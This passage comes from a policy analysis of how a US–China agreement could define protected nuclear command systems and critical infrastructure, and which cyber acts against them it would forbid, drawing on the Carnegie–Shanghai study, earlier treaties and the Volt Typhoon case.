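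**A state may blame its rival for a third party's operation.** This is the only one of the three routes for which Acton gives a real example of the mistake. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, recalled that the government assumed Iraq was responsible. The culprits were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. The case did not involve a nuclear crisis, but it shows officials blaming the enemy they already had in mind.

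A state could believe it had suffered a cyberattack when nobody had broken in. If an old computer failed during a crisis, the people who ran it might prefer to blame an attack.

A good definition of protected systems would help with only some of these problems. Spies could use it to know which networks to stay out of. To deal with malware that spreads, the definition would have to include the conventional networks connected to nuclear ones, or the ban would need a separate duty to contain malware. The definition could not stop outsiders who never agreed to it, so the two governments would also need a way to ask each other about an intrusion.

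### The Carnegie–Shanghai study

Perkovich and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to turn these concerns into proposals for the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies launched the project in 2017. The participants included retired American generals and scholars from the Chinese military's National Defense University. They worked from public information and published their results in English and Chinese in April 2021. Both governments had welcomed the project but not promised to endorse its findings.

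The study lists eight functions of NC3:

1. monitoring and keeping exclusive control of nuclear forces
2. supporting decisions, planning and operations
3. warning of an imminent attack
4. keeping each level of command informed
5. providing secure communications with national leaders
6. supporting maintenance, upgrades and safety
7. withstanding attempts to subvert the flow of information and orders
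8. maintaining high standards of safety, security and secrecy

The last two are standards for a system to meet rather than functions it performs, so a treaty could not use them to decide whether a particular computer was part of NC3.

The researchers identify three factors that make the problem worse between the United States and China. First, the two countries' nuclear forces and doctrines differ so much that neither understands well how the other's nuclear command is connected to its conventional forces. Second, they disagree about who is stronger in cyberspace. The Chinese experts saw China as the weaker side, which made them worry about missing an American intrusion. This view may also lead China to underestimate how grave a threat Americans would see in Chinese spying on their NC3. Third, entanglement is growing. The Pentagon was planning to link the sensors and communications of all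 its armed services, and officials had said that this network would be "intertwined" with NC3.

A disagreement about the nuclear relationship underlies these factors. Unlike its Russia policy, US policy toward China is not based on the idea that each country must remain vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. China therefore fears that Washington wants to be able to destroy or block its nuclear forces. American officials worry more that China will use force against its neighbours, some of them US allies, and keep the United States from defending them.

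The study's recommendations start with steps that each government could take alone and in secret. Before a cyber operation, officials should review its foreign-policy consequences, its technical side effects, the chain of command, the possible loss of intelligence sources and its legality. The researchers then explore four mutual commitments:

- **No intrusion into "core" NC3.** Neither side would enter the other's most important nuclear command systems through cyberspace.
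- **Approval at the top.** Only the leaders who could authorise nuclear use could authorise a deliberate attack on NC3, including a cyberattack.
- **Protection for strategic satellites.** The two sides would rule out some or all attacks on satellites used for early warning and similar tasks. If they ruled out every kind of attack, they would not have to agree on where NC3 ends or explain what a dual-use satellite is for.
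- **Control of third parties.** Each government would restrain groups under its direction, people operating from its territory, users of cyber tools it had developed, and allies over whom it had considerable influence.

The two teams disagreed most about the promise to stay out of core NC3. The Chinese participants generally welcomed it and said it would reduce the pressure on China to build more nuclear weapons and keep them on higher alert. The Americans mostly thought it inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any conflict, feared that the promise would weaken deterrence and doubted that China would keep it. They preferred that each government study the risks of its own operations and rehearse them in exercises. The Americans stressed a shared interest in controlling third parties, but the Chinese doubted that commitments to do so were feasible in the political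 climate of the time.

The Americans and the Chinese also disagreed about where to begin. The Americans wanted China to acknowledge its offensive cyber forces and explain its doctrine. The Chinese wanted trust first, and argued that asking for such information without trust was another form of spying. Everyone agreed that the governments should quickly start a dialogue on cyber risks to NC3.

There is reason to discount the Chinese team's enthusiasm somewhat. Its members said China would not be inclined to attack American NC3 because they doubted it could do so as effectively as the United States could attack China's. If they were right, China would have given up little by making the promise in 2021, but would give up more as its capabilities improved. The American objections have a similar weakness because they come from the side that expected to give up more. Both positions may have changed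 in five years, so a drafter should treat them as starting points rather than as the governments' current views.

### The disclosure problem

Suppose China tells the United States that a certain cable station carries orders to Chinese missile brigades. American spies then know where to look, as do American commanders choosing targets if war breaks out. If China says nothing, an American team may break into the station's network without realising what it carries, or do so deliberately and claim not to have known.

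Perkovich and colleagues offer three alternatives to a complete shared list, each requiring less disclosure or agreement. The two sides could agree on a generic description of core NC3, drawn from command posts, early-warning systems, nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, the links between them, and essential support such as power. Each side could instead name only the systems it was willing to reveal. Or a government could name nothing and accept that the other side might stray into its core systems without breaking the promise.

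Under the least demanding option, a government that found an intruder in a core system would complain to the state it suspected, which would then have to withdraw or give a convincing explanation. If the suspected state was innocent, it could help to find the real intruder. Governments would not have to name any systems in advance, but an intruder would still learn from a complaint that it had found something important and that the other side could detect it. Some governments would rather keep quiet and watch. Others might call every military network "core" to drive out spies. The procedure also takes time, a serious weakness against an AI agent that can break in and act within hours.

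China would give up more than the United States by disclosing its nuclear command systems. The United States has published the names and purposes of many of its systems, while China has traditionally seen ambiguity as a way to offset American advantages. Requiring both countries to list the same number of systems would therefore look fair but place a much heavier burden on China. Some participants in the study thought secrecy was also dangerous, because a stronger state that knows little about a weaker one may overreact in a conflict.

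Naming large, visible equipment gives little away, because a rival already knows about the main early-warning satellites and radars. The secrets are in the software, the suppliers and the less obvious links. This suggests combining a list of the visible systems, a narrow functional description of the rest, and a complaint procedure for intrusions into systems that nobody has named.

A commercial telecom link used by nuclear forces is hard to protect by either name or function. Naming it would mark it as a target, and an intruder could not recognise it from a description of its function. A rule protecting civilian telecommunications in general might work better, since the government would not have to reveal which lines its nuclear forces use.

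### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a rule about command networks without naming any of them. Their top military officers signed it in Moscow on 12 June 1989, and it took effect on 1 January 1990. According to *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, military officers had never led such negotiations before.

The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), published in the United Nations Treaty Series, defines interference with command and control networks as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit the operation" of the signals and information systems through which a party controls its forces. It required each party to take measures to prevent its forces from interfering with these networks "in a manner which could cause harm to personnel or damage to equipment" on the other side.

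The agreement also had a complaint procedure much like the one Perkovich and colleagues later proposed. Forces that detected dangerous interference and believed the other side's forces were causing it could notify them. If the other side established that it was responsible, it had to stop quickly. An annex set out radio frequencies and standard phrases for such messages, and a joint military commission was to meet at least once a year to discuss compliance.

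Russia Matters has suggested the clause as a model for preventing cyber incidents between the United States and Russia. It has two features worth copying. It covered command networks in general, so nobody had to prove that a network was nuclear. It also defined interference by its effect, so it could apply to methods the drafters had not thought of.

Its limits are just as important:

- It applied only in peacetime, and only when the two sides' forces were operating near each other. A hacker in another country would usually fall outside it.
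- It covered the armed forces, so a civilian intelligence agency could interfere without breaking it.
- Interference counted only if it could harm people or damage equipment. Copying data or hiding in a network would not have qualified.
- Its definition of equipment left out spacecraft. Damage to an early-warning satellite would therefore not have counted as damage to equipment, although interference with a satellite link might have counted if it endangered a ship or an aircraft.
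- It preserved the right of self-defence, and either side could leave with six months' notice.

The agreement is therefore better evidence that two rival militaries can define interference than that they would accept a ban on entering each other's nuclear networks. A similar clause would fit naturally in the memorandum on crisis communication that the American and Chinese militaries promised in September 2026. It would need to drop the requirement that forces be near each other, which makes little sense in cyberspace.

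### Would states give up the option of attacking NC3?

The main objection to all these definitions is that states see military value in disrupting an enemy's nuclear forces and will not give up that option. *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Jones, 2019) says that denying a country the use of its nuclear forces could be the key to "avoiding or limiting damage from a pending strike". If a president believed that missiles were about to be launched at American cities, even a short delay could save many lives. Access to an enemy's command network can also reveal that no attack is coming, which may calm a crisis.

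The United States has promised to defend several Asian countries, which worry that it would hesitate if China could destroy American cities in return. For American planners, this strengthens the argument for being able to limit that destruction, because the ability makes the promise more believable. To Beijing, the same ability looks like preparation to disarm China, whose policy depends on having enough weapons left to retaliate after an attack. Both views are reasonable given what the other side might do.

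One reply is that the attack would probably not work well. Acton argues that a cyberattack could at best be a "pause button", because nuclear-armed states have several command systems and could find ways to launch without the damaged ones. The attacker also could not test the operation properly. But a military that has already spent heavily on limiting damage may not be persuaded, since cyber tools would add relatively little to the cost and even a short pause could give it time to destroy more missiles on the ground.

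A better reply is that the threat of a cyberattack changes what the target does long before any war. A state that fears losing contact with its forces may give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch. It may remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use because it fears someone could hack them, build more weapons, or plan to launch on warning. Each step makes a mistaken or unauthorised launch against the attacker more likely, even if the cyberattack would have worked perfectly. Jones herself warns that an operation against NC3 could provoke a nuclear response.

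Another possible answer is to limit the promise to peacetime, as Perkovich and colleagues suggest. Governments would remain free to attack once fighting began, but wartime cyberattacks often depend on pre-positioning, or gaining access in advance. A peacetime ban on entry would therefore take away much of the wartime option, as military planners would know. If the ban let governments prepare access in peacetime, their adversaries would have little reason to feel safer.

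Neither government could inspect the other's hackers to check compliance, but Acton argues that fear of retaliation could enforce the promise, because the target might find the intrusion and respond in kind. This depends on detection, which the Chinese experts feared they could not do reliably. Acton also cites the 2015 agreement on commercial spying as evidence that such promises can work, but its record is disputed, so it offers weak support. He is more convincing when he says that two states would have stronger reasons to keep a promise that helped to prevent nuclear war.

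If governments still refused to give up cyber operations against another state's NC3, they could at least promise that only a head of state or government could approve one. Acton recommends a version of this, as do Perkovich and colleagues. The promise would be much weaker than a ban, and outsiders could not check it, but both sides would keep all their capabilities. It would also extend the principle behind the Lima statement from a leader's own nuclear weapons to operations against a rival's. The governments would still have to agree on which systems the promise covered. They could use a broad definition that included dual-use networks, because operations against the covered systems would need the leader's approval but would not be forbidden.

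## Defining the protected power grids and other critical infrastructure

Nuclear command systems are hard to define because governments hide them. Power stations and hospitals are in plain view, but there are tens of thousands of them, and many other businesses can argue that society depends on them too. A drafter has to decide how many of these facilities to protect, and describe them clearly enough that an officer planning an operation can tell whether the target is protected.

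### The American and Chinese definitions

The US definition of critical infrastructure dates from a law passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It covers systems and assets so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health (Congressional Research Service, *Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The law lets the executive branch choose the industries. The current list of 16 sectors comes from a memorandum that Joe Biden signed in April 2024 (White House, *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, 2024).

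China's closest equivalent is "critical information infrastructure". The details are in a State Council regulation of 2021, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) gives in English.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What the term covers | Physical and virtual systems and assets | Important network facilities and information systems |
| Harm that makes a system critical | Its incapacity or destruction would debilitate security, the economy, or public health or safety | Its destruction, loss of function or a data leak could gravely harm national security, the economy, people's livelihood or the public interest |
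| Named sectors | Chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, defence industry, emergency services, energy, finance, food and agriculture, government, health care, information technology, nuclear power and materials, transport, water | Telecommunications and information services, energy, transport, water, finance, public services, e-government, defence science and industry, "etc." |
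| Who designates | The president sets the sectors, advised by the Department of Homeland Security, which also identifies the most important organisations | The government department in charge of each sector |
| Is the list public? | The sectors are public, but the lists of priority assets and organisations are not | The sectors are public, but the regulation does not provide for publishing the designated systems |

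The two definitions name different harms. If an intruder copies a bank's customer records but leaves everything running, the bank has suffered a data leak, which the Chinese definition includes, but not the "incapacity or destruction" in the American one. A treaty that protected critical infrastructure "as each party defines it" would carry over this disagreement. China's list also does not name health care or food. They may fall under "public services" or "etc.", but an American officer could not be sure.

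Even Chinese companies waited a long time to learn whether they would be designated as critical infrastructure operators. DigiChina's *After 5 Years, China's Cybersecurity Rules for Critical Infrastructure Come Into Focus* (2021) calls this one of the most important unanswered questions in Chinese technology policy. Under China's critical infrastructure regulation, each department writes its own criteria, applies them, and notifies the operator and the police ministry, but nobody has to tell a foreign government. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raises fines and applies more broadly abroad. The amendments leave this system of designation in place.

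The ban must also define the territory it covers. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of the amended law, notes that the phrase for "within the PRC" excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, although Beijing considers all three part of China. A ban on attacking infrastructure "within the PRC" would therefore leave Taiwan's grid unprotected, and Washington would be very unlikely to sign a ban that protected it as Chinese infrastructure. The simplest solution is to protect infrastructure in the territory each government administers, though a two-party ban would still not cover Taiwan, Japan and other third parties.

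National lists also change. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that a campaign group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants Washington to add AI as a new sector, including model weights, chips and data centres. The space and cloud computing industries have made similar requests, Johnson adds. If a treaty referred to the US list, Washington could extend China's obligations to every American AI laboratory without Beijing's consent. The treaty should instead fix the list at signature and require both sides to agree to additions.

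### Listing sectors: what Biden gave Putin

On 16 June 2021, at a summit in Geneva, Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors and told him they should be off limits to attack. A month earlier, a ransomware attack by criminals had forced the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast, to shut down for days. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Biden called the items "16 specific entities", Infosecurity Magazine reported, but they were whole sectors. The "commercial facilities" sector, for example, includes hotels, casinos and shopping centres.

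The two presidents also asked experts to work out "specific understandings about what's off-limits", according to CyberScoop's *Biden says he gave Putin list of 16 sectors* (2021). Two days after the summit, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's Cyber Red Line Is Prime for Putin Challenge, Experts Say* (2021) predicted that Russia would almost certainly test Biden's resolve. On 2 July REvil, a Russian-speaking gang, attacked customers of the software company Kaseya and disrupted up to 1,500 businesses.

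A smaller case that September is more useful to a treaty drafter. BlackMatter, another Russian-speaking gang, locked the computers of NEW Cooperative, a grain business in Iowa, and demanded $5.9 million. The gang had publicly promised to spare critical infrastructure, and the cooperative argued that it qualified because food and agriculture is one of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors. BlackMatter replied that the cooperative was too small to count. A government lawyer could make the same argument about a treaty that named only sectors.

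Russia arrested 14 alleged members of REvil in January 2022, at Washington's request. It invaded Ukraine the following month, and the talks ended. A Russian official said in April the Americans had closed the channel.

This is weak evidence about whether China would respect a list of sectors. Biden's list protected only the United States, Putin made no public promise to observe it, and the attackers were criminals whose links to the Russian state were uncertain. The experts also had only eight months to turn the list into something more precise.

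### Listing facilities: India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have protected specific facilities by treaty for more than thirty years. On 31 December 1988 they agreed not to take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging each other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers reactors, plants that enrich uranium or make fuel, and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites.

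The agreement between India and Pakistan took effect in 1991, and the two countries first exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities in January 1992. Each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list, but the exchanges continued, even during the Kargil war of 1999. The 35th took place on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the two countries had bombed each other's air bases. Neither government publishes the lists. The agreement bans "any action", so it should also cover a cyber operation that damages a reactor, although the negotiators probably did not have cyber operations in mind.

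It is hard to know how much of this restraint is due to the agreement. Bombing a reactor could spread radioactive material across a shared border, so states have good reason to avoid it even without a treaty. The sites are also few and easy to recognise. A blackout, by contrast, does not contaminate the attacker, and a national grid has thousands of parts.

If governments tried to list those parts, their lists might become long and inconsistent, as an American one did. The Department of Homeland Security asked state governments to nominate critical assets, and its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service, the entries ranged from nuclear power plants to petting zoos. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations separately. Governments would have a stronger reason than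 these officials did to pad their lists if a treaty put every listed building off limits to foreign hackers.

A selective list would show attackers which facilities a government considers most important. The locations of large substations are no secret, but knowing which twenty the government most fears losing would be very valuable to an attacker. The 2024 memorandum keeps the US list of "systemically important entities" from the public for much the same reason. A state reveals less by listing every facility of a given type, such as all its hospitals or all its nuclear power stations, because a complete list doesn't show which ones matter most.

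Coordinates would also be of little use to someone working through a network. A list for cyber operations would have to name the organisations and perhaps give their internet addresses, which change far more often than physical locations. Naming grid companies would be easier in China, where two state-owned firms deliver most of the electricity, than in the United States, which has about 3,000 electric utilities.

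### Setting a threshold of harm

A threshold definition protects any system whose loss would cause more than a set amount of harm, whatever its industry. The US government already has a classified list based on this kind of threshold. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes it as a list of assets whose loss would have catastrophic national or regional effects. Officials consider deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation and damage to national security. In May 2021 the list had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top category.

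That number is far more manageable than 77,069, but some state governments refused to nominate assets because they could not model what would happen if one failed. If officials cannot predict this for infrastructure in their own state, a foreign intruder who sees only part of a network is unlikely to do better.

A threshold is easiest to test in the electricity sector, because engineers routinely measure electricity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets mandatory security standards for the main grid. One of them applies stricter rules to a power plant's shared control computers if they could, within 15 minutes, disrupt at least 1,500 megawatts (MW) of generating capacity, which is the output of one very large power station. The figure comes from the reserves that grid operators keep in case they suddenly lose supply, so it measures danger to the grid as a whole, not how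 many homes would lose power.

A treaty that prohibited only attacks cutting off 1,500 MW or more would have permitted the first confirmed blackout caused by hackers. On 23 December 2015, intruders switched off substations at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. Estimates put the lost load at around 130 MW, less than a tenth of the threshold. Even if that estimate is badly wrong, the attack would still have fallen below the threshold, because reaching 1,500 MW would have required customers to be using an average of 6.7 kilowatts each, roughly as much as three electric kettles.

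A lower threshold could cover it, but would also cover much smaller targets. Two of the thresholds below come from the rules on when American utilities must report power failures to the Energy Department.

| Threshold | Would it catch the 2015 attack? | What else would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 MW lost | No | The loss of a very large power station, or of several smaller ones together |
| 300 MW lost for 15 minutes (US reporting rule) | No | The loss of part of a big city |
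| 100 MW lost | Yes, narrowly | The loss of supply to one aluminium smelter or large data centre |
| More than 50,000 customers cut off for an hour (US reporting rule) | Yes | A blackout in one small city |

Megawatts are a poor measure of harm to civilians. A single AI data centre can use several hundred megawatts, so cutting power to one company could count as worse than blacking out a whole region of Ukraine. The number of customers who lose power is a better measure, but a hospital with a thousand patients may count as one customer. A fixed figure also has different effects in different countries, since a loss of 1,500 MW is about a thousandth of peak demand in China but was probably more than a twentieth of Ukraine's in 2015.

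Two other choices matter as much as the number. The first is whether to add attacks together. If each attack counts as a separate event, an attacker could cut off 1,560 MW through twelve operations the size of the Ukrainian one and stay under the limit. The second is whether to count the harm an attack did or the harm it could have done. If only actual harm counts, a government could try and fail to black out a capital without breaking its promise, but if potential harm counts, the two sides will argue about engineering models that neither wants to show the other.

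An organisation's size is easier to check than the harm that an attack on it would cause. A proposed US rule on reporting cyber incidents would cover organisations in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors with more than a certain number of employees or a certain revenue, which an outsider can often look up. But a size threshold alone could miss a small company that runs the only water plant in a valley.

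Thresholds therefore seem more useful for judging an incident afterwards than for defining in advance what an attacker must avoid. For example, the two governments could agree that if a suspicious power failure affects more than 50,000 customers, the affected government is entitled to an urgent answer through their incident channel.

### When the grid also powers military bases

Critical infrastructure was a military target before it was a legal category. The Congressional Research Service traces the concept to the years between the world wars, when American and British theorists looked for industrial systems whose destruction might win a war with relatively little effort. Military bases now buy much of their electricity from civilian utilities. Biden's 2024 memorandum warned that in a conflict, adversaries would probably try harder to compromise US infrastructure, partly to hinder American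 forces.

Exempting the parts of a grid that serve the military would remove much of a treaty's protection, because most large grids supply some base or arms factory. US law has a category of "defense-critical" electric infrastructure, which a Chinese planner could cite to justify an attack on a civilian power line. There is little reason for the exemption in peacetime, when cutting power to a naval base through the city grid would be a grave act and could start a war.

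In war, the law of armed conflict applies. "Dual-use" is not one of its legal categories, so an attacker must decide whether an object is a military objective or a civilian one. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it meets two conditions:

- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

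China has joined the protocol, while the United States has not but accepts this definition. The United States interprets it more broadly than many states do, to include some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort.

A substation that powers a naval base can meet both conditions even if it also powers homes. The attacker must still take feasible precautions, such as choosing a line that feeds only the base. The attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Much of the harm from attacks on electricity is indirect. After American and allied aircraft bombed Iraq's power stations in 1991, water and sewage plants stopped working and disease spread. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. Its judges found reasonable grounds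 to believe that, even where a power facility might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive.

These rules give less protection against cyber operations than against bombing, because states disagree about whether switching off a grid without damaging it is an "attack". Hospitals have stronger protection, which they lose only if someone uses them to commit acts harmful to the enemy, and then normally only after a warning has been ignored.

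A bilateral ban on cyber operations against hospitals should continue when war begins. Both countries already have to respect hospitals in war, so the ban would not take away any lawful option from either side. In wartime, a ban on attacking the grid should give way to the law of armed conflict, at least for parts of the grid that qualify as military objectives. Military planners are unlikely to accept a ban on switching off a substation by computer while the law allows them to bomb it. The ban could also make matters worse for civilians if a commander chose to bomb the substation instead, since engineers can often restore a switched-off substation within hours.

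The treaty would have to define the start of a war narrowly. Otherwise a government could treat a collision between two ships as the beginning of hostilities and black out a port. One option is to keep the ban in force until a party gives written notice that it considers itself in an armed conflict with the other. A state planning a surprise attack would not send the notice, but it could not then claim that the treaty had allowed its blackout.

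As with NC3, a ban that lapses in war gives governments a reason to gain hidden access to infrastructure in peacetime, which the United States already accuses Volt Typhoon of doing. Drafters would have to decide whether to forbid that access too.

### A short list or a long one

The more sectors a ban covers, the more a government must give up to comply. A ban covering all 16 sectors that the United States designates as critical infrastructure would include communications, government offices and arms manufacturers, which are among the main targets of foreign intelligence services. If the treaty forbade entering protected systems, both states would have to stop much of their spying or violate the treaty almost immediately. They would give up less under a treaty that forbade only disruption, but if it covered many sectors, military planners would still lose many options.

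A longer list of protected sectors also makes a ban harder to monitor. Criminals and state hackers constantly break into companies in these sectors, and each intrusion could lead to an accusation. If the treaty appears to fail every week, few officials in either government will defend it for long. Officers would need legal advice on doubtful cases, such as whether a hotel chain or a software supplier was covered. An AI agent moving through a network could also cross from an unprotected company into a protected one before anyone had checked.

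A ban limited to the grid would be much easier to understand. Power companies are usually recognisable from their names and equipment, and a blackout is hard to hide. But the grid is also perhaps the civilian system with the most military value, so a grid-only ban would require only the most difficult concession. Adding hospitals would require the two governments to give up little more, because shutting one down brings almost no legitimate military benefit. They would also have an easy promise to keep while they learned whether they could trust the harder one. Intelligence services do want some hospital data, such as medical research and the records of foreign officials, so the rule should protect the treatment of patients and leave data theft to a separate provision.

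MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the current dialogue cannot deliver agreed red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, and that technical experts should first exchange methods for testing models. They see the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a possible model for later understandings, because each leader affirmed a policy his government already favoured for its own reasons. A similar declaration on hospitals might meet that standard, but one covering 16 sectors almost certainly would not.

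The best argument for a long list is that a failure in one system can disrupt others. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, and power stations may need gas from working pipelines. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. Pharmacies across the country struggled to fill prescriptions, and hospitals went unpaid for weeks. A short list limited to services such as hospitals and power suppliers would omit both Change Healthcare and China's National Time Service Center, whose signal the power grid uses.

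Supporters of a long list also worry that a government might treat an omission as permission. If a treaty names only grids and hospitals, a government might move its hackers to waterworks and banks, which might leave the country attacked no better off.

Careful drafting could partly solve both problems. The treaty could state that leaving a sector off the short list does not permit attacks on it, and that the UN norm on critical infrastructure, weak as it is, still applies. It could also define the list by function rather than by type of company. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already uses a set of 55 "national critical functions" to study how one failure leads to another. A clause that protected the supply of electricity to the public and the treatment of patients would cover an attack on a payment processor or a time signal if the attacker meant to stop either function.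 It would not cover an attacker who stopped one by accident, unless the treaty also made governments responsible for effects they should have foreseen.

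## Choosing the prohibited acts, from reconnaissance to disruption

Once drafters have chosen which systems to protect, they still have to define which acts against them are prohibited. The ban could start at any point in an operation, from the first scan of a network to a power outage. Starting earlier gives more protection but requires both governments to give up more spying, and neither is likely to give up much.

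### Where a ban could start

| The ban starts at | What it catches | What it misses | What both states would have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Every intrusion that begins with a search for weak machines | Intrusions that begin with a bribed employee or a bought password | Routine mapping of each other's networks |
| Entry | Spying and sabotage alike | Scanning, and tools that stay at home | All spying inside protected systems |
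| Hidden access | Intruders who stay | Intruders who copy files and leave | Long-term spying and pre-positioning |
| Preparing a disruptive tool | Destructive software planted in the target | Intruders who can do damage with the victim's own software | Planting such software |
| Disruption | Blackouts, stopped pumps, blinded radars | Everything that comes before | Peacetime sabotage, which neither state admits to |

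A ban on scanning would fail almost at once. Security companies, universities, criminals and spies scan the internet for vulnerable machines every day. A power company that logged every scan could report thousands of violations in a week, most of them by people with no link to any government.

However, software can scan a system and break into it in a single act. In 2026 the US Justice Department seized web addresses behind QScan, a tool run by a company in Nanjing. The department said China's Ministry of State Security and armed forces were its main users, and that hackers had used QScan and a companion tool to breach the Federal Reserve, the Energy Department and other agencies. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes QScan as a vulnerability scanning system, but according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal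 Reserve*, it also infected devices automatically. A clause that permits scanning should say that the permission ends when the software uses a flaw it has found.

Entry is easier to define. Someone enters a system by using it without its owner's permission, whether with an exploit or a stolen password. The definition should also cover equipment that is compromised before it arrives. *“Hacking” Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Kier, Rand and Thies, 2022) cites a 2013 warning from a Pentagon advisory board that a capable state could plant faulty hardware in American NC3. The owner would then unknowingly install the intruder's equipment, without anyone breaking into the network in the usual sense.

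A ban that started at keeping hidden access would not cover an intruder who looked around and left. It would need a limit on how long an intruder could stay, and any limit would be arbitrary, even if the concession to spies may seem fair. Such a ban may also become less useful as AI agents improve, because a state that can break in again within hours has less reason to stay. A ban that starts at entry still needs a rule on hidden access, because some intruders are already inside. Without a duty to leave, a government could keep access it gained before signing and still comply.

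Governments can build disruptive software at home and test it on copies of the target's equipment. Outsiders cannot see this work, and banning it would mean limiting possession of software, which is very hard to enforce. The ban could instead apply from the moment someone plants the software in a protected system. Acton points out that attackers may have to plant malware in peacetime and leave it dormant, whereas a missile stays with its owner until the order to fire.

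Some intruders don't need a special tool. The hackers who cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 opened breakers through the power companies' own control software. Before such an intruder acts, investigators may find a stolen password but nothing they could call a weapon.

Even a ban limited to disruption has to define disruption, and the definition should include falsifying data as well as stopping machines. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly built to destroy Iranian centrifuges, also showed the plant's operators normal readings while the centrifuges failed. Shifting a country's standard time signal by a fraction of a second could cause failures in networks that rely on it, even though the shift would not switch anything off directly.

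### Three tests: effect, access and purpose

An investigator could judge an operation by whether it disrupted anything, whether it entered a protected system, or whether the people behind it intended sabotage.

The effect test is closest to what both governments have already accepted in the UN infrastructure norm, and their intelligence services could tolerate it. Its flaw, like the norm's, is that it permits pre-positioning. A state would break the rule only when it used its hidden access, probably in the first hours of a war, when the rule would be least likely to restrain it. Effects can also be hard to recognise because, as Acton notes, a well-designed cyber weapon can make a loss of data look like a malfunction.

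The access test depends on whether an outsider gained access, which the victim's computers may have recorded. Investigators don't have to know why someone outside the company used an engineer's password to log in to a pump's controls. The test therefore treats spies and saboteurs the same way, which makes it easier to apply but much harder for governments to accept. It also covers people who enter by mistake, such as a team whose AI agent moves from a supplier's network into a power company's. A fair rule would require them to withdraw and report the error, and would treat the entry as a violation only if they did not.

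The purpose test is closest to what governments object to. Washington treats Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group it accuses of hiding in infrastructure, as an unacceptable provocation because it believes the aim is sabotage. In 2024 American officials discovered that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into major telecom companies and obtained senior officials' calls and text messages. This did serious damage, but SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* points out that the United States does similar things to its own adversaries.

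Technical evidence rarely proves the purpose of an intrusion, because the same password lets an intruder read a control screen or operate it. The best proof would be a written order or an intercepted conversation, but a government that had either would seldom publish it for fear of losing the source.

Governments do use purpose tests internally. Barack Obama's 2012 directive on cyber operations, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, defined intelligence collection partly by its primary purpose. American lawyers could apply that definition because they could ask their own officers what an operation was for. A purpose test works badly as a treaty rule because investigators from another country, such as China, cannot ask those officers.

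A drafter could try to save the purpose test by adding a presumption. Hidden access to a power station's controls, for example, would count as preparation for sabotage unless the accused state gave a convincing alternative explanation. But to explain the access, the state would have to admit to it, which it would almost never do. The presumption would therefore turn the purpose test into an access test for those systems.

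### Volt Typhoon: how US agencies inferred sabotage

Microsoft publicly described Volt Typhoon in May 2023. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Microsoft concluded with "medium confidence" that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Some of the victims were on Guam, a Pacific island with important American bases.

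Nine months later the US government was more certain. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported the group's years of hidden access and assessed "with high confidence" that it was pre-positioning itself in office systems to reach and disrupt operational technology.

They gave several reasons for ruling out ordinary espionage:

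- The choice of victims did not fit. Some were small organisations with weak security that provided an essential service to a larger organisation or an important location.
- After obtaining working accounts, the intruders did little except study the network. Security companies had also seen them fall silent at this point without taking data.
- They came back to renew their access. At one organisation they probably copied the password database from three central servers over four years.
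- They tried to reach operational technology. In one confirmed case they had entered a control system and were in a position to enter a second.

The inference is probably right, but each piece of evidence has another possible explanation. A patient spy would also renew old passwords. An intelligence service might gain access without a plan for using it, or study a port's networks to help choose targets for missiles. In at least one case the group copied files, including diagrams of electrical equipment, which could help either a saboteur or an analyst writing a report on the American grid. The choice of victims is the most persuasive evidence, because China seems unlikely to learn enough from a small water company to justify years of effort.

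Specialists still describe the campaign differently. Bamber and Shelley call it a long-running espionage campaign that analysts assessed as pre-positioning for a conflict over Taiwan. Under a purpose test, China would violate the prohibition by pre-positioning but not by spying.

### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

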